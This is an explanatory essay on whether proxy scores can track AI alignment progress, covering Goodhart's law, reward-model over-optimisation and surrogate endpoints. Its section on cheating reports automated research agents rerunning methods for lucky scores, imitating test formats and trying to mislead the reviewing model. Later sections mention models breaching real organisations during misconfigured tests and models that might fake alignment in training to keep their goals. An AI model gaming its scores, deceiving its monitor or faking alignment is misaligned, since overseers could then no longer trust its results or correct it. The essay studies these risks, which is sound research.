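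The agents mostly relied on familiar methods. Of their proposals for reducing sycophancy, 98% trained the model on non-sycophantic answers it had written itself, an approach based on earlier research. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey, the share of headroom closed on sycophancy fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. When they stopped the agents from reading one another's results, the share fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Each figure comes from a single run, and the two starting figures differ by about six points, about as much as the apparent benefit of sharing results.

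### Attempts to cheat

Rank and colleagues (2026) and Wen and colleagues (2026), whom Chen and colleagues cite on this point, had already found that automated researchers are prone to cheating. Chen and colleagues therefore searched the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning, and confirmed cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4%. Some of these attempts involved more than one kind:

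- In 26, the agent submitted an unchanged method again in the hope of a luckier score. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model".
- In 10, the agent made training data that imitated the format of a test.
- In 8, the agent tried to mislead the model that reviewed its proposal.

Only one of the 39 cheating attempts reached the top three for its failure, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked well. The researchers excluded all 39 from the reported results. Repeating a run exploits the same noise that inflates the best score among 150 honest attempts. A team can correct for both by scoring the winning method again on fresh questions.

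The 2.4% is a minimum, because it includes only cheating that the monitor found. Claude Opus 4.8 made the final decision on each suspicious record, and the agents used the same model, so it could have missed the tricks it was most likely to consider legitimate. Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. A system that pursued a high score more strongly might tamper with the scoring or select favourable results. The low rate among the present agents is weak evidence of how often that would happen.

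### Failures without a benchmark

The agents had scores to improve because researchers had already identified all ten failures and built tests for them. Chen and colleagues warn that other failures have no benchmark, either because they first appear in the most capable models or because they seemed too minor in weaker ones. They cite Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In July 2026, as Anadolu Agency reported, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April.

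Six months earlier, Leike had reported that agentic misalignment was essentially zero. The breaches do not strictly contradict this. The score came from scenarios such as a threatened shutdown, while the breaches happened in hacking tests, and whoever set up those tests is partly to blame. But it would have been wrong to conclude from the score that Claude models would not harm anyone while working on their own.

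Chen and colleagues suggest building software that turns a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test that is hard for models to recognise as one. They also propose training a model on the failures of earlier generations to predict which failures the next generation is likely to have. Either would shorten the time between an incident and a usable score, but only the predictive model could help before the first incident.

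Some failures may also take much longer to measure. Five agents could try about 150 methods in two days because each training run took half an hour and the tests were short. If a failure appeared only after a model had worked on a task for two days, five agents, each testing one method at a time, would need 60 days to try 150 methods.

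## When an imperfect score points the right way

Chen and colleagues' agents used a score to decide which methods to keep. Leike had argued for working this way in his 2022 essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He wrote that many problems become much more tractable once researchers have a system that at least barely works and a proxy metric for judging whether a change improves it. Without a metric, the best evidence of progress is other researchers' judgment, and alignment researchers largely disagree about whether there has been any.

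The metric doesn't have to be right about every change. Suppose 70% of the changes it approves help by 1 point and 30% hurt by 1 point. On average, ten approved changes then gain 4 points in total. But if each harmful change hurts by 3 points, ten changes lose 2 points in total on average. Researchers therefore need to know both how often the metric is wrong and how much damage its errors do.

Leike concedes that nobody can optimise any metric indefinitely, but he claims that some metrics are useful for a while before researchers need a better one. Whether he is right depends on how long those metrics stay useful.

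### Small steps and large steps

Leike compares a proxy metric to a gradient, the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. The comparison can be made exact. Let g be the gradient of the true goal and h the gradient of the proxy. If a change moves the system a small distance ε along h, then

change in the true goal ≈ ε × (g · h)

The inner product g · h multiplies the matching components of the two gradients and adds the results. It is positive when the angle between the gradients is less than 90 degrees, so following a proxy can lead to improvement even when the two gradients point in quite different directions. This holds only for small steps, because the approximation gets worse as ε grows.

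Suppose a team has 10,000 training examples and uses x thousand to make answers accurate and y thousand to make them clear, with x + y = 10. The true value of the result is ln x + ln y, so each extra thousand examples for either purpose helps less than the last. The team's metric measures only accuracy, so the proxy is x.

| Proxy x | True value | Change in true value per unit of x |
|---|---|---|
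| 2 | 2.77 | +0.38 |
| 3 | 3.04 | +0.19 |
| 5 | 3.22 | 0 |
| 8 | 2.77 | −0.38 |
| 9 | 2.20 | −0.89 |

The last column is 1/x − 1/y, because each example the team adds for accuracy leaves one fewer for clarity. Starting from x = 2, raising the proxy also raises the true value until x = 5. Beyond that, the proxy keeps rising while the true value falls, and at x = 8 the true value is back where it started. A team that extrapolated from the starting slope would expect a jump from x = 2 to x = 9 to add about 2.6 to the true value, but the jump would actually lower it by 0.6.

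The team would also go wrong if it ignored the limit on examples. If y stayed fixed, more accuracy would always help. The harm comes entirely from what the team gives up to raise the score, which the score doesn't measure.

### Over-optimisation in language models

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. To trace the whole rise and fall in answer quality with human raters, researchers would need many new ratings at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers set aside 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.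 They then optimised a language model against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the language model's answers had really improved.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. To measure how far the answers had moved from the original model's, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new answers, of

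log(probability under the new model / probability under the original model)

For best-of-n sampling this comes to about log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.4 for the best of 10 answers and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed these two curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The coefficient α describes the early gain and β how quickly it wears off. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak of each curve:

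| | Distance d at the peak | Gold score at the peak | Distance at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | α / 2β | α² / 4β | α / β |
| Reinforcement learning | e^(α/β − 1) | β × e^(α/β − 1) | e^(α/β) |

With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain from best-of-n sampling peaks at d = 2.5, which means choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. The gain disappears at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion answers to each prompt. Needing so many answers protects a team from the worst over-optimisation. Reinforcement learning lacks this protection because each training step starts from the model produced by the previous one.

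Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Larger proxy models could take more optimisation before the gold score fell. More data helped too, but only above about 2,000 comparisons, since proxies trained on fewer did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved results, but training on the same 2,000 four times did not. Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same divergence, although the researchers had expected the larger one to exploit the proxy sooner. The larger model gained less because it started from a higher score. The researchers tested only these two sizes, and neither model was capable enough to manipulate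 the proxy deliberately. They warn that the curves may no longer hold once models can.

In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, the prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, the proxy picked "A sponge". From 100, it picked a muddled description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score and a much lower gold score. From 30,000, it picked a description of a pothole, which the gold model rated above the sponge. The gold model's own scores are therefore questionable, which the averages hide. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want.

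### How far a given amount of data reaches

Some newer methods train a model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, and they also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning fits their results well, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the evidence is stronger for the rise and fall in win rate than for the exact formula.

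Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the divergence from the original model, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

This result comes from a simplified model in which each answer's true value is drawn from a bell curve and the optimiser must find a good answer using only the comparisons. Moving further from the original model helps only while K is below about log M. Beyond that point, the optimiser can't use the data to identify better answers, and more pressure risks over-optimisation.

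The test of the rule used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score rose with the square root of log M, as predicted, even when random noise had reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxies, log M without the square root fitted about as well.

Under the idealised rule, collecting more ratings gives only limited protection against over-optimisation. Increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, supports only about 40% more gain, and doubling the 300,000 would add less than 3%. Aouad and colleagues have not tested the rule with human preferences, and they selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a language model against the proxy.

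### Why the true score falls

Random error alone wouldn't make the true score fall. If a proxy equals the true value plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, selecting for a high proxy score brings a true gain of

proxy gain × variance of true value / (variance of true value + variance of noise)

With equal variances, half of any gain in the proxy score is a gain in the true score. The true score rises more slowly than the proxy, but it keeps rising. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold scores eventually fell, so they conclude that something else also affected the scores. They mainly blame answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, for example, the proxy may go on rewarding length in answers that are already far too long.

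A toy example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how a proxy can look reliable until somebody optimises it. A model gives one of three answers. Two are common, with probabilities of 49% each, and their true quality is 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of only 2% and a quality of 0.4, but it has a superficial feature that earns it the highest proxy score. The proxy ranks the two common answers correctly, so in an ordinary sample it appears to work. Best-of-n sampling then gives these results:

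| Answers to choose from | Average true quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.47 |

A set of five answers usually includes both common answers and rarely includes the bad one. With 100 answers, the bad one appears 87% of the time, and the proxy picks it whenever it appears.

Protection also depends on how extreme the proxy's errors can be. In 2024, Thomas Kwa and colleagues proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that limiting the KL divergence from the original model may give no protection if the errors are heavy-tailed. This means that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. Suppose the proxy's error on an answer from the original model exceeds t with probability 1/t². An error above one million then occurs once in a trillion answers. Training could produce a model that gives such an answer one time in a thousand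 and otherwise behaves as before. Its average proxy score would rise by at least 1,000, but its true quality would hardly change and the divergence would be only about 0.02. If the errors followed a bell curve, the same divergence could raise the average by at most 0.2 standard deviations.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, loosening the limit on divergence raises the true value. The reward models they examined appeared to be light-tailed. But developers can't infer from either result how an unexamined reward model will behave, and errors in practice are often not independent of quality, as the example of answer length shows.

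### Incomplete scores and when to stop

In the example of accuracy and clarity, the metric left out something the team cared about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this problem in general. In the model, people care about several attributes, the system optimises only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. In one example, the designers of a website that recommends content care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the well-being of the community, but measure only the first two. As the system optimises those two, true value rises at first and then falls below where it started. The same happens with any other pair.

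They proved that optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy for long enough makes people arbitrarily worse off under two conditions. Pushing any attribute further must eventually become impossible or not worth the sacrifice, and at least one unmeasured attribute must be able to fall far enough to do serious harm. In the training example, the true value falls without limit as the number of examples for clarity approaches zero. A guaranteed minimum of 1,000 such examples would keep the true value from falling below 2.20. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a related result for large spaces of outcomes. Aouad and colleagues describe the paper as showing that an agent optimising such an objective performs catastrophically with high probability.

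Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved a result that supports Leike. If the metric includes the attributes people currently care about most, relative to the resources each requires, then raising the metric improves the true value near the present state. When priorities shift, people can choose new attributes and continue. The team should measure accuracy at x = 2, though it should have measured clarity if it had started at x = 8.

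The proof requires small steps between updates. If the team moved 4,000 examples at a time, it would go from x = 2 to x = 6, see that clarity now mattered more, and go back to x = 2. The true value would alternate between 2.77 and 3.18 and never reach 3.22. The proof also assumes that the system doesn't destroy unmeasured things when doing so doesn't raise the score. Without that assumption, the safest policy in the paper's model is to switch the system off immediately. People also have to know which attributes matter most at each point, which is a large part of what alignment researchers are trying to find out.

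Instead of updating the metric, a team can stop training early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) works out when to stop for simple simulated agents. It represents an agent's behaviour as a point whose coordinates record how often the agent takes each action in each situation. The possible behaviours form a solid with flat sides, and a reward is a direction in this space. Training moves the agent in the proxy's direction until it hits a side, then along that side. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90 degrees, the first stretch always increases the true reward. Each time the path turns at a side, the true reward may start to fall.

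Their rule is to stop training when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times its greatest possible rate, where θ is the largest angle that could separate the proxy from the true reward. If θ is 30 degrees, training should stop once the proxy rises at less than half the greatest possible rate.

Karwowski and colleagues tested random pairs of rewards in grid worlds and other small environments. The true reward fell from its peak in 19.3% of the experiments. This figure depends on how they generated the rewards, so it is not an estimate for language models, but it shows that fully optimising a flawed proxy doesn't always do harm. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time. It also lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any possible true reward might fall. They therefore recommend it mainly where avoiding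 a fall is essential. The rule no longer guarantees against a fall if the team underestimates θ.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have long relied on imperfect scores. Measuring a treatment's effect on deaths can take years, so they often measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as blood pressure or tumour size.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is a well-known case in which two drugs improved a score, the number of irregular heartbeats, but more than doubled the death rate. Heart attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, and doctors already prescribed drugs that suppressed these beats. Researchers first confirmed that a drug suppressed them in each patient, then randomly assigned these patients to the drug or a placebo. The 1991 results covered two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. Over an average of ten months,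 63 of 755 patients on these drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo.

The link between irregular beats and death was real, but it held among patients who had not taken the drugs. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice had proposed a stricter criterion for a surrogate. Its central condition is

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

Once researchers know a patient's surrogate measurement, knowing which treatment the patient received should not help them predict the outcome any better. The whole effect of the treatment has to pass through the surrogate. The heart drugs did not meet this condition because they also affected the heart in ways that a count of irregular beats did not capture.

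A team can apply the same test to an alignment score. Suppose it has two training methods and collects answers from each that scored 8 out of 10. If experts find that 80% of the first method's answers are correct but only 65% of the second's, the score overrates the second method's answers relative to the first's. Checking that high-scoring answers are generally better than low-scoring ones would not reveal this.

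Prentice's condition is hard to establish, so medical statisticians also look at past trials to see whether treatments that improved the surrogate also improved the outcome. Alignment researchers could do the same with past training changes. If a score favoured ten changes and careful human evaluation confirmed eight of them, that would be encouraging, but the 95% confidence interval for the true confirmation rate would run from about 44% to 97%. A developer would need to check dozens of changes to estimate that rate to within about 10 percentage points.

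The comparison with medicine may make alignment scores look more reliable than they are. A drug company chooses among a limited number of compounds, whereas reinforcement learning makes thousands of small adjustments, each chosen because it raises the reward. This makes a loophole in the score much more likely to affect the result.

### Keeping a score informative

A penalty on KL divergence is a common precaution in RLHF. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It did not improve the best gold score available at a given divergence, although they warn that this may depend on their settings. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the benefit is limited because the penalty restricts how far the model can move, but the model still optimises a flawed proxy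 within that range. Some developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty because it can limit useful changes.

**Held-out tests.** A test kept out of training can reveal over-optimisation, but it becomes less informative when a team keeps retesting until its system passes, even if nobody trains on the test or tries to cheat. In the earlier example, 10% of the 1,000 systems were aligned and the test gave the right result 90% of the time, so passing on a single attempt raised the chance of alignment to 50%. Now suppose luck decides part of each result, and the team responds to each failure by making a trivial change and testing again. Within 20 attempts, a misaligned system has an 88% chance of passing at least once. If the team stops at the first pass, the chance that its system is aligned is only about 11%.

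Researchers can address this objection by limiting the attempts, reporting how many they made, and keeping another test unused until the end. If the system in this example also passed one fresh test of the same quality, the chance that it is aligned would rise from 11% to 53%.

Combining tests helps most when they make different mistakes. Three tests of this kind, each used once, would pass only 0.1% of misaligned systems if their mistakes were independent. A system that passed all three would have a 99% chance of being aligned, though 27% of aligned systems would fail at least one test. If the tests made identical mistakes, the second and third would add nothing, and the chance would stay at the 50% it was after one test. Three judge models from the same family therefore provide much weaker evidence than a human trial, a behavioural audit and a tool that reads internal activity. The GPT-4o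 update of April 2025 showed the danger of similar measures, since users' ratings counted both in its training and in the decision to release it.

**Replacing a worn-out score.** A team can watch for the point at which a score stops working if it has some ground truth to compare it with. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of models trained on legal reasoning, tracks the correlation between proxy and true reward over a moving window of recent answers. A healthy proxy stays near 1, and a worn-out one drifts towards zero or below. The correlation can also drop merely because recent answers have become very similar, so a low value is a reason to investigate. The study's second measure compares total gains:

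regret gap = proxy gain − a × true gain

Here *a* is the number of points the proxy gained for each point of true reward in the first tenth of training. If *a* is 2, and by the end the proxy has gained 10 points and the true reward only 3, the gap is 10 − 2 × 3 = 4. This calculation assumes that the proxy worked properly at the start.

In RLHF, developers can replace the score by collecting new human feedback on the current model and training a new reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit of covering the same distance d in k rounds, each with a new reward model, as

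extra gold score = β × d × log k

The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds. Still, it suggests that several small stages are better than one large one, for much the same reason as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof.

**Checking against scarce ground truth.** Which answers a team checks can matter more than how many it checks. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) studies how to use a limited number of trustworthy labels to repair a proxy before optimising it, and concentrates on which answers to label. In the example with three answers, 50 labels on the original model's ordinary output would include the bad answer only once on average. If the team instead labelled 50 answers, each the highest-scoring of 100 under the proxy, about 43 would be bad, and the fault would be obvious. These labels would reveal little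 about mistakes among ordinary answers, so a team should also check some at random. It also needs to repeat the process after repairing a fault, because optimisation will then favour different answers.

### Scores that rise with general ability

A score can also improve for reasons unrelated to the alignment method. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues combined many models' results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one measure of general ability, then calculated how closely each safety benchmark correlated with it. Several popular benchmarks correlated strongly, including TruthfulQA, which OpenAI had used to evaluate InstructGPT. A developer could therefore raise a model's safety scores by making it larger and claim progress in safety research.

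Brier scores tracked ability, because a model that gets more answers right usually has a better Brier score. Calibration error, which compares confidence with accuracy, tracked ability much less.

A gain on a score that correlates with ability can still be real, since a model that knows more may tell users fewer falsehoods. Researchers can often find out whether a particular alignment method caused the gain by applying it to one copy of a model and not to another. They should still measure ability afterwards, in case the method changed it.

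Comparing different generations of models is harder. Suppose that, among past models, safety scores rose by half a point for each point of ability. A new model gains 20 points of ability and 8 points of safety. Based on the past trend, safety should have risen by 10 points, so the scores show no safety progress beyond what the gain in ability would explain. This adjustment is rough because companies tend to improve ability and alignment at the same time, so subtracting the effect of ability may also remove some real progress in alignment.

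### Progress that may not carry over

All these checks concern systems that researchers can evaluate now. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay from late 2025, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic argues that success on current systems is weak evidence about much stronger ones. He thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned. But when he wrote, people could still read a record of what a model had done and judge it, so they could find a fault, change the training and check whether the fault had gone. Researchers can't do this once a system's work becomes too complex to judge, because they no longer have ground truth to check against.

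Hubinger adds that the faults found so far have been easy to detect. Misaligned models have stated their intentions in their written reasoning, and researchers could provoke bad behaviour with invented scenarios. More capable models may hide their misalignment better. He worries about training models on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business, because it rewards them for gaining resources and influence. A model with long-term goals of its own might then behave well in training to stop developers from changing those goals. In early 2024 he put the chance that this would be a catastrophic problem at 20–25%, and it remains his main worry because developers have done little such training.

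Under the gradient condition, a metric that works for today's models supports the next small step, but not a jump to a system that differs in the ways Hubinger describes. Leike largely accepts this in the 2022 essay, writing that current metrics "definitely won't be able to track progress all the way there". He argues that they only have to help researchers build a system that is aligned and capable enough to do better alignment research than people can, and that this system can help with the harder problems.

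Hubinger supports this plan but doesn't want to depend on it. Aligning the automated researcher may require solving some of the hard problems, and there may be too little time to leave them until the end. People who have never worked on these problems will also struggle to tell whether the system is making progress.

Evidence from current models can still inform estimates of risk from future ones. In 2024 Hubinger gave a 5–10% chance that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, would by itself produce catastrophic misalignment. After seeing that much larger models remained predictors without goals of their own, he lowered this to 1–5%. The evidence was relevant because developers had kept enlarging models in the way he was worried about. They have done much less training on long real-world tasks, so good scores on current models are weaker evidence about whether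 that training would produce misalignment.

Hubinger proposes building models with known faults now, especially faults that arise from training on long tasks, to keep a feedback loop on stronger systems. He also hopes to rely more on interpretability, since a more capable model may be better at acting aligned during a test but not necessarily better at avoiding thoughts about doing so. He expects that developers will eventually have to train some systems without being able to check whether the training worked. Their best evidence would then come from earlier trials of the whole procedure on models in which they had planted faults.
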